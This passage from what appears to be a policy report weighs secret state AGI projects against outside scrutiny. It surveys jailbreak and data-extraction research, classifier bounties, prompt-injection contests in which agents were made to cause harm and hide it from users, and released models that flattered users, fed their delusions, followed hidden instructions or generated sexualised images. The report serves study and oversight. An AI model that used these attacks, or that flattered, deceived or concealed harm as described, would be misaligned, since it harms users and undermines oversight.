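Anthropic's conduct in 2026 gives some support to both sides. It held back Mythos Preview though its own policy didn't require it, which shows that a company can put caution ahead of sales. But the delay was short. On June 2 Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards robust enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. By June 12 it had released Fable 5 with safeguards that it considered substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Anthropic still rated the risk from misalignment as very low in its assessment of the new models, but noted that Fable 5's general availability created new ways for harm to arise. The dates show how quickly a commercial developer can move from restriction to release, but they don't prove that Anthropic rushed.

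Removing commercial pressure may give military pressure more influence. Aschenbrenner imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because of ambiguous safety results, just as they learn that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that a government project would handle this competently, only that it would do better than startups. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution largely on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. Secrecy could make such mistakes harder to correct, because fewer people could challenge the estimates. A publicly run project modelled on Apollo would also avoid commercial pressure, without needing the same secrecy.

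### Safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven safety features that could reduce the risks if the government centralised AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should.

| Feature | What it would require | Reliance on people outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports on dangerous abilities, an emergency channel and a protected way for staff to dissent | Congress may need to strengthen whistleblower law |
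| Pause protocols | Power for any technical employee to halt training, and a safety case before each new stage | The Board decides whether work may continue |
| Board oversight | Technical experts who can approve or block major training runs and internal uses | Congress grants the powers, and independent experts fill some seats |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team to check safety practices and another to estimate the chance of catastrophe | An inspector general could run the audits, with recruits from independent evaluators |
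| Intelligence and scenario planning | A separate body to track rival states and plan for crises | Think tanks could study public information |
| Verification project | Technology for checking whether states obey an AI treaty | Nvidia and foreign researchers could help build it |
| Automated research plan | Limits on how much authority and speed AI researchers may have | The Board approves the plan |

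The Board depends most on outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests METR, Redwood Research and FAR.AI as sources of expertise independent of the AI companies. He wants Board members to have the same access to information, staff and data centres as on-site contractors, which is much deeper access than companies now give outside evaluators. But members would presumably need clearances, and couldn't freely publish what they learned.

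A classified project could also reduce the supply of such experts. METR and similar groups built their skills partly by testing commercial models. If the project replaced those models, fewer people outside it would have the experience to judge its work.

None of the seven features would let an outsider publish evidence of a fault without official permission. The closest thing to public disclosure is an existing law that requires the Defense Department's inspector general to report to Congress twice a year. The reports must be made public within 60 days, but the government can withhold anything that might threaten national security, and that exception could cover most findings about a dangerous model.

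Hastings-Woodhouse also concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's. A project that followed her rules would therefore probably have to pause, even if its leaders believed a rival was catching up. If they continued anyway, the public might never find out.

### Questions in dispute

Both sides want to keep model weights away from thieves and hostile states. They disagree about what else secrecy would protect and what it would cost, which depends on several questions of fact:

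- Have outsiders found serious faults that developers missed, or mostly minor ones that staff would have found anyway?
- Do some faults appear only when huge numbers of people use a model for ordinary purposes?
- Have academics and independent evaluators discovered things that developers would not have found or published themselves?
- When an AI system causes harm, who notices, and who tells the public?
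- How much would Congress and the public still learn about a classified project?
- Do government testers continue to publish their findings as national security agencies become more involved?
- Could cleared evaluators with deep access find as many faults as a larger public, and get them fixed without publishing?
- In cryptography, where governments have long worked in secret alongside public researchers, which faults did secrecy hide and which did outsiders find?

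## What outsiders found by attacking released models

People outside the AI companies have found serious weaknesses in released models since at least 2023. Small research teams did much of the early work with ordinary accounts. Later, developers and governments began offering prize money to hundreds or thousands of people at a time. Companies rarely publish what they already knew, so it is often unclear which of these weaknesses they had missed.

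### Small teams with ordinary accounts

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran an automated search on open-weight models for text that made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. The same text often worked on commercial models from OpenAI and Google, and occasionally on Anthropic's, though the team could only query these models. The team told the developers before publishing, and the companies blocked the particular examples, but the weakness remained because the search could generate new ones.

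Researchers had known for about ten years that specially made inputs could fool neural networks, so developers had reason to expect some vulnerability. It was more surprising that one attack could work on several companies' models. A developer that tested only its own model couldn't have learned this.

A second team, many of whose members worked at Google DeepMind, showed that ChatGPT could leak its training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues describe extracting more than 10,000 distinct passages, word for word, with about $200 of queries. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI then blocked the prompt they had used, but the model still contained the memorised text.

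In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues copied one layer from each of two small OpenAI models through a paid interface for under $20. They also worked out the width of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but withheld the number. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response, which suggests they either hadn't known about the leak or hadn't thought it urgent. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* cites this work as a reason for caution, since an evaluator with extra access could use the same kind of attack to learn a developer's trade secrets.

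These two leaks partly support the case for secrecy, because a project that sold no access would not expose its training data or design to outside users. But a model trained on secret documents might still memorise them and repeat them to staff who had no need-to-know.

### Two tests of Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate AI models that check what goes into and comes out of a chatbot and block text on forbidden subjects. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an exercise in which invited outsiders attacked an early version. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public and reported the outcome in a post also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Both the exercise and the demonstration offered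 rewards for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single approach that got detailed answers to all the test questions.

| | Invited exercise | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week in February 2025 |
| Who could take part | 405 people, out of 800 applicants | Anyone |
| Participants reported | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | Eight, on chemical weapons |
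| Feedback | Usually one retry after partial marking | Immediate automatic grading |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

The open crowd's success is hard to compare with the selected group's failure because the two groups attacked different systems. The selected group faced an early version that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical as a product and probably harder to break. The public demonstration dealt with chemical weapons, as did an improved version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. If Anthropic used that version or a similar one, the public faced a much more permissive filter.

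The rules also differed, since participants in the demonstration could see at once whether an attempt had worked and adjust it. Anthropic points out that real attackers would have no such grader, and that in normal service the company could investigate suspicious accounts and repair the filters. It left the filters unchanged during the demonstration.

Even the headcounts count different groups. Sharma and colleagues counted people as active if they had made at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. The figure of 339 matches the number who passed the demonstration's first question, so it may leave out people who tried but passed no questions.

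One success is also too few to support much of a conclusion. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, and attackers found a universal jailbreak about once every 3,700 hours, the invited group would still have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. The number of hours the group actually spent is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

The results show that when capable outsiders fail for a long time to break one system, that is only weak reassurance about a related one. None of the 113 reports from the invited exercise showed answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail given by a model without safeguards. The safeguards in the public demonstration also held for five days, so a test that stopped then would have found no universal jailbreak. In the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, and Anthropic paid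 them $55,000 in total.

The invited testers exposed a mistake that Anthropic had apparently missed. The software around the model kept sending up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) after the filter had flagged an answer as harmful, which explained one report that had looked like a universal jailbreak. Other successes were also less serious than they looked. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best-scoring attackers mostly took advantage of the grading, for example by producing very long answers that happened to contain many of the expected terms.

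Willison was disappointed that the target was a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that target because a novice would need reliable answers at many stages of a complicated process. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent stages, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. That reasoning applies better to a novice than to a trained chemist who is stuck at one stage, so Willison's objection still has merit.

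Anthropic kept using outside testers as it developed the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes their January 2026 successor, which went through more than 1,700 hours of attack. No attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, supported the work, and UK AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI tested various versions. The result was good, though the attackers put in less than half the estimated effort of those in the public demonstration.

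### Contests over AI agents

Public contests have since moved from chatbots to agents, which are models that act through tools such as email, web browsers and code editors. An attacker can type a request directly or hide instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. The second technique, called indirect prompt injection, can make an agent act against a user who has done nothing wrong.

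*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI from March 8 to April 6, 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, some not yet released, in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour tested. Hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

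According to Gray Swan, UK AISI was the main sponsor and its staff handled all appeals that needed a human judge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also helped fund the $171,800 in prizes, which paid outsiders to attack their models alongside their competitors'.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and reused them in a new test. Most models broke their rules in nearly all the settings within 10 to 100 tries. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer.

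A successor contest at the end of 2025 set a harder task. In most settings, the attacker had to make the agent both do harm and hide it from the user in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models over three weeks. They succeeded 8,648 times and against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

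These rates aren't forecasts of real attacks, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which harmful action to aim for, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. The rates also can't be compared with those of the earlier contest, because the tasks and the counting method had changed.

Comparing the models is more useful, since about the same number of people attacked most of them. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. Of the collected attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google had clearly improved something, but there is no evidence that the contest was the reason.

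The contests then became regular events. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several developers, for attacks on the software that companies use to run their agents. Gray Swan has trained an automated attacker on contestants' attacks, so it can repeat some of what they discovered without them.

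According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the main reason to keep holding such contests is that real attackers adapt to each defence, while a fixed list of known attacks soon goes out of date. CAISI helped plan the analysis of the late-2025 contest and received its data.

### What took a crowd

Each of the early academic findings came from a handful of specialists, and a classified project could hire people with similar skills. Comparisons between developers would be harder to reproduce. If the government merged the companies into one project, there would be fewer independently trained models to test for shared weaknesses.

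The contests needed many people, but perhaps mainly to find a few very good attackers. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of attack that worked across different models and settings with only small changes. Four people supplied all the attacks in four of those families. One person's template worked in 21 of the 41 settings and on nine models.

A project that picked 30 of the 464 contestants at random would have had about a 76% chance of missing all four of these people. A real project would choose for skill, so it should do better. But Anthropic chose its invited testers partly for experience, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. Other contestants might have found the same attacks if they had spent longer looking.

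The number of successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts throughout the contest. The number of different weaknesses found probably grew more slowly, because contestants could reuse a method that had worked on one model against another.

Developers often already knew about the general problem. When Anthropic launched its public demonstration, it warned that the filters might not stop every universal jailbreak, and the companies that sponsored the agent contests presumably expected some attacks to work. The outsiders supplied working examples and measured how one company's model compared with another's. These findings can help a developer that already knows its product is vulnerable learn how vulnerable it is and which defence to repair first.

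Some of these faults would also matter less in a classified project. A jailbreak requires a user who wants to misuse the model, and the project would have few users, all of them vetted. But prompt injection can happen when an honest user asks the agent to read a document that contains hostile text. Intelligence staff who used an agent to sort captured files or foreign web pages would face that danger every day.

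Outsiders can attack only the models they have access to. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) notes that external researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and had to use public models instead. The lack of access also ruled out the kind of open contest that had produced the most widely effective attacks.

### Whether publishing attacks helps attackers

Anyone who publishes a working attack may teach it to criminals, who can quickly turn it into a product. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, a Russian-speaking criminal posted instructions on an online forum on March 31, 2026, for getting past Claude's safeguards. By June 21, about twelve weeks later, he was advertising a hacking tool built on them. The account comes from a security company, and some of the claims about how well the methods worked come from the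 criminal himself.

The criminal was promoting his own methods, so a ban on academic publication wouldn't have stopped him. A better test of the objection would compare how often criminals use researchers' published attacks with how often they use researchers' unpublished ones. The studies of these contests don't include that comparison.

Most researchers publish much less than they find. Dziemian and colleagues released the software for their test, along with 95 attacks on Qwen, an open-weight model, after checking that those attacks failed on every closed model. They gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and sent the complete data to UK AISI and CAISI. The organisers of the earlier contest planned to release test cases but keep their ranking of models private. The public learned that every model had failed, and roughly how, without getting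 a set of instructions.

This approach prevents academics outside the participating institutions from fully checking the results or building defences against attacks they haven't seen. Dziemian and colleagues partly address this by offering to run their full test on request, but Gray Swan still controls the test.

Waiting for a repair is also harder with AI models than with ordinary software. A company can fix a software bug by rewriting the faulty code, but blocking one harmful prompt may leave many similar ones that work. Because attacks carry over between models, a researcher who tells only one developer may leave the others exposed.

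*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system to deal with this. Testers would file reports in a standard form and follow agreed rules. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws, not only security holes. A shared service would pass each report to everyone whose product might be affected. The proposal borrows from software security, where coordinated disclosure has a long record. It is still a plan, and no measurements show that it would get AI flaws fixed faster.

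The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 shows what can happen when a report reaches the government without wider review. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the jailbreak behind the order to restrict Anthropic's newest models came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds competing models. Anthropic said the government didn't explain its concern in any detail in its letter.

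Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, said she was the only outside expert to have read the report. Kahn wrote that she found the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk, while Techzine reported that she denied there had been a jailbreak. In both accounts, she thought the restriction was a mistake.

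More than a hundred security experts, including Moussouris, signed an open letter to the Secretary of Commerce calling for the government to withdraw the order and re-examine the analysis behind it. They argued that defenders needed the models to find flaws before attackers did. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The letter may not have been decisive, because Anthropic was also due to meet officials in Washington. But the experts could make their case only because they knew about the order and had used the models.

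### Legal protection for testers

Someone who attacks a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Contests and bug bounties protect their participants by giving permission in advance, but they don't cover an academic who wants to test something the organisers left out, or a user who finds a fault by accident and investigates further.

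Longpre and colleagues want developers to offer safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend that both developers and policymakers provide them, for safety research as well as formal audits. They would protect only auditors who follow established good practice, and they don't want to shield anyone who causes real harm from liability.

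These promises would be worth much less in a classified project, because a contractor could waive its own terms of use but could not exempt anyone from the laws on classified information.

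## Bad behaviour that came to light after release

Many faults appear without an attacker, as when a model flatters, misleads or insults people who are using it as its developer intended. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an unusually well-documented example, because OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong and journalists later interviewed the staff involved.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finishes training its chat models with reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they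 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

Most of the tests before release gave good results. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, found nothing alarming about the model's behaviour. OpenAI also tried several candidate versions on a small share of users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The flattery therefore counted as a success in the trial. OpenAI's published guidelines for the model discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no release test for it.

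OpenAI says some of its expert testers felt the model was slightly off and worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company released the model after insiders had already found the fault. Either way, OpenAI chose the results of the user trial over its testers' judgement.

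The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. Users started complaining almost at once. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) collected other examples that people had posted online. A critic of the AI industry posed as someone who had stopped taking medication and left their family because of radio signals coming through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the decision. Another user asked in misspelled English for an estimate of his IQ, and ChatGPT put it at 130 to 145. Emmett Shear, who had briefly run OpenAI in 2023, and Clement Delangue, the head of the AI company Hugging Face, joined the criticism.

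By Sunday OpenAI had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was in use for at most five days. OpenAI was also watching its own usage data that weekend, so it is hard to tell how much the public complaints hastened the decision. But the complaints were specific, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged the problem on Sunday.

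OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two post-mortems, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller one, published on May 2, OpenAI admitted that launching the update had been the wrong decision, that its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and that its release notes had given users too little information about the changes. It promised to add such a test and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the evidence was hard to quantify.

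The rollback didn't entirely remove the sycophancy. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that these included GG, the March version that OpenAI restored. The company kept GG because it didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. According to the same investigation, OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model until August, with GPT-5. Experts told Fortune (2025) in May that sycophancy affected the whole industry and had no easy fix.

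A secret project with a good test might have caught the April fault, because the sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. Outsiders clearly contributed publicity. OpenAI's testers had raised their doubts with the people in charge and been overruled, whereas users posted screenshots where everyone could see them.

 

### Hidden instructions in Grok

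Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on his social network, X. Anyone can ask it a question and everyone can read the reply, so a change in its behaviour quickly becomes visible.

In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and then asked to see its reasoning. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the answer revealed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI engineer said that an employee had added the instruction without understanding the company's culture, and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out.

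In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no evidence, in replies about baseball, animals and taxes. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics and got one of these replies. xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The company said this person had bypassed its review process for such changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

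xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It didn't name the person responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* speculated that it was Musk, but conceded that it had no proof. Users could see that something had changed, but only xAI could find out who had changed it.

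On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. Over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Because the prompt was public, journalists could connect the line with the posts. xAI removed the line on the day of the posts, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

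xAI's own explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length, pointed to different instructions. An update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back old lines that told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering, to keep its replies engaging, and not to worry about offending people. xAI said it had identified these lines through ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused Grok's replies. It then deleted the old code and apologised.

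Outsiders couldn't have run those experiments on the live system. They could notice the fault and suggest a cause, but they had to take xAI's diagnosis largely on trust. The May incident also shows why a developer's internal rules may not be enough, since xAI's review process failed and users saw the result the same day. The February instruction was a crude version of the secret loyalty that Forethought worries an AI could have, and ordinary users uncovered it with a question. The kind of loyalty Forethought has in mind would be much harder to spot than a chatbot that keeps changing the subject.

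### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly, including some of children. Interest rose sharply after Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on December 31.

The people in the pictures were among those who raised the alarm. CBS News reported that one woman posted her original photograph beside the altered one and asked how it could be legal. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a post from Grok's account that admitted "lapses in safeguards". Such posts are poor evidence of what xAI knew. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026) points out that a user had prompted Grok to write an earlier apology, while xAI stayed silent for days. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when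 CBS News asked it for comment.

Because the account was public, outsiders could measure the problem without the company's help. They used different samples and definitions:

| Who counted | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | 53% contained people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 525,000 images, sorted by two AI models and partly checked by hand | At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women |
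| Center for Countering Digital Hate | A random sample of 20,000 images | About 65% were sexualised; 101 of these showed children |

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) appeared on January 5, while Grok was still generating the images. The newspaper's figures come from Conger, Freedman and Thompson's *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), which also reports the Center's findings. The newspaper found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The Center counted underwear and swimwear as revealing clothing, which helps explain its higher percentage.

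The Center found 101 images of children in its sample and estimated from them that Grok had made more than 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone means the total could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives the number as "at least 23,000", but the sample does not support treating that figure as a minimum.

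X limited image creation to paying users on January 8. On January 14 it said that nobody could use Grok's public account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards, and that the restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app or website. Conversations there are private, so nobody outside the company could count the images, and reporters had to test the product themselves. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts and found that it sometimes complied even when they said the person in the picture had not consented.

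Official investigators could demand internal information but took much longer. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and by October had still not decided whether X had broken the law. It used its formal powers to examine how X assessed risks and handled complaints. It also found that some accounts without age verification could still see pornography on X, a fault that the image counts didn't cover. X fixed this, and the company behind Grok, by then called SpaceXAI, added restrictions to the separate app after talks with the regulator.

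Around half of Grok's images were sexualised, so a few testers with the right prompts could have found the problem in an afternoon. The outside counts established its scale and contradicted a post from Grok's account that had called the images of minors "isolated cases".

### Chatbots and delusion

Outsiders can measure less of a chatbot's behaviour when its conversations are private. Journalists investigating what ChatGPT was doing to vulnerable people had to rely on users who shared their transcripts and employees who agreed to speak to the press.

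Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously because they feared for their jobs. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter that he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

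The cases don't establish how often this happens or how many of these people would have become ill anyway, but they do show that OpenAI missed signs of distress in its own data. Altman and other leaders received strange emails from enthusiastic users in March 2025 and asked staff to look into them. But the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not distress. OpenAI later began looking for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

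Some employees had seen the danger much earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who did policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicide, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the newspaper that some of the harm to users had been foreseen. As with the April update, the public learned what insiders had thought only because they spoke to reporters.

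An earlier article by Hill on chatbots and delusion also led to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, which examined sycophancy as a subject for possible oversight.

### Measuring the effect on users

Academics have tried to measure what heavy use and constant validation do to people. In late 2024, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. The researchers had expected the new, more humanlike voice to matter, but it made no difference. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used ChatGPT the most.

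That result doesn't show that ChatGPT made them worse, because lonely or distressed people may use it more. The study also needed OpenAI's cooperation, so it was not strictly outside scrutiny.

Later comparisons focused on how the models behaved. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and at giving advice suited to a particular condition, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT group simulated mental health crises and also found a significant improvement, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests support OpenAI's claim that the new model was safer, but they also found remaining weaknesses, which a company has less reason to advertise.

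OpenAI's figures suggest that the most serious signs are uncommon. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, it found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, and unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. Yet if the same rate applied to the 981 people in the month-long study, there would be about an even chance that none of them had such signs.

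### Why testing misses rare harms

Suppose a model causes serious harm in one in 100,000 conversations, and testers sample conversations at random. The chance that they see at least one case in *n* conversations is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ.

| Conversations | Expected cases | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

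A developer that checks 10,000 test conversations will therefore probably miss the fault. If the public has a million conversations a day, the fault will cause harm about ten times a day. If one affected user in ten recognises the harm and reports it, the developer will get about one report a day.

Good testers write prompts aimed at the faults they suspect. If their prompts make a one-in-100,000 fault a hundred times more likely, 10,000 conversations would produce about ten cases. So large numbers of users matter most for faults nobody has thought to look for. OpenAI wrote after the April episode that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems, because it can't predict every issue.

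The length of test conversations matters as well as their number, because ten thousand short tests would reveal little about a fault that appears only after a thousand messages. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations, and some of the people in the New York Times investigation had talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day over weeks.

Testing on more users doesn't help if the developer measures the wrong thing. OpenAI ran its trial with real customers but measured approval and return visits, so a larger trial would have produced more evidence in favour of the flattering version. OpenAI learned things from free-form complaints that its measurements had missed.

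### Harm that release itself causes

Wide release also caused much of the harm that it revealed. If xAI had kept Grok's image editor inside the company, strangers could not have used it to undress people in millions of pictures. A classified project with a few hundred vetted users would avoid such an episode, and no teenagers would confide in its model. Nor would it face the commercial pressure behind some of these decisions. In October 2025, after GPT-5 had proved safer but less popular, the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. An accompanying memo set a goal to raise daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

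This is a strong argument against treating the public as a test group. A developer could release a model in stages instead. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 conversations and 500 million people each have one conversation a week, it happens about 5,000 times a week. Releasing the model to 1% of those people first would cause about 50 cases a week, still enough to notice if the developer looks for the right signs and listens to complaints. After the rollback, OpenAI promised something similar, an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback.

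The argument is weaker for faults that don't depend on having consumers. A classified project might also train its model on its users' approval, and those users might also prefer to hear that they are right. VentureBeat warned businesses that a flattering chatbot could steer employees towards poor technical choices and approve risky code. An intelligence analyst who asks the model whether a theory about a foreign government is sound would face the same problem, and far fewer colleagues would be able to compare answers. A project without customers can also harm outsiders, as AI agents did in 2026 when they entered other organisations' computer systems during tests.

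Hidden instructions may be the hardest fault for a classified project to expose. Users noticed Grok's because millions of people could question the model and compare its replies in public. In a secret project, the person who added a hidden instruction might also help decide who could question the model.

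## What academics and independent evaluators learned through access

Grok's faults showed up in conversation, but researchers can find other faults only by retraining a model, reading its reasoning or comparing versions saved at different stages of its training. They can do some of this work with only a customer account, but much of it requires the developer's help.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues, a group of academics and independent researchers, used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a Python programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security hole. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model harmful in unrelated areas.

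*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that about 20% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, as were about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's. Misalignment also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model. These percentages depend on the questions and the strictness of the grading, so they don't predict how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

By June 2025, OpenAI's own researchers had reproduced the effect with a stricter grader in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. As a control, they trained GPT-4o on correct answers to the same programming requests, and it did not become misaligned.

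Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice they had generated in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set made the model broadly misaligned, and more so than insecure code did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors had slightly more effect than absurd ones, which is worrying because a person checking the training data is less likely to notice them. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when an automatic grader rewarded it for wrong answers.

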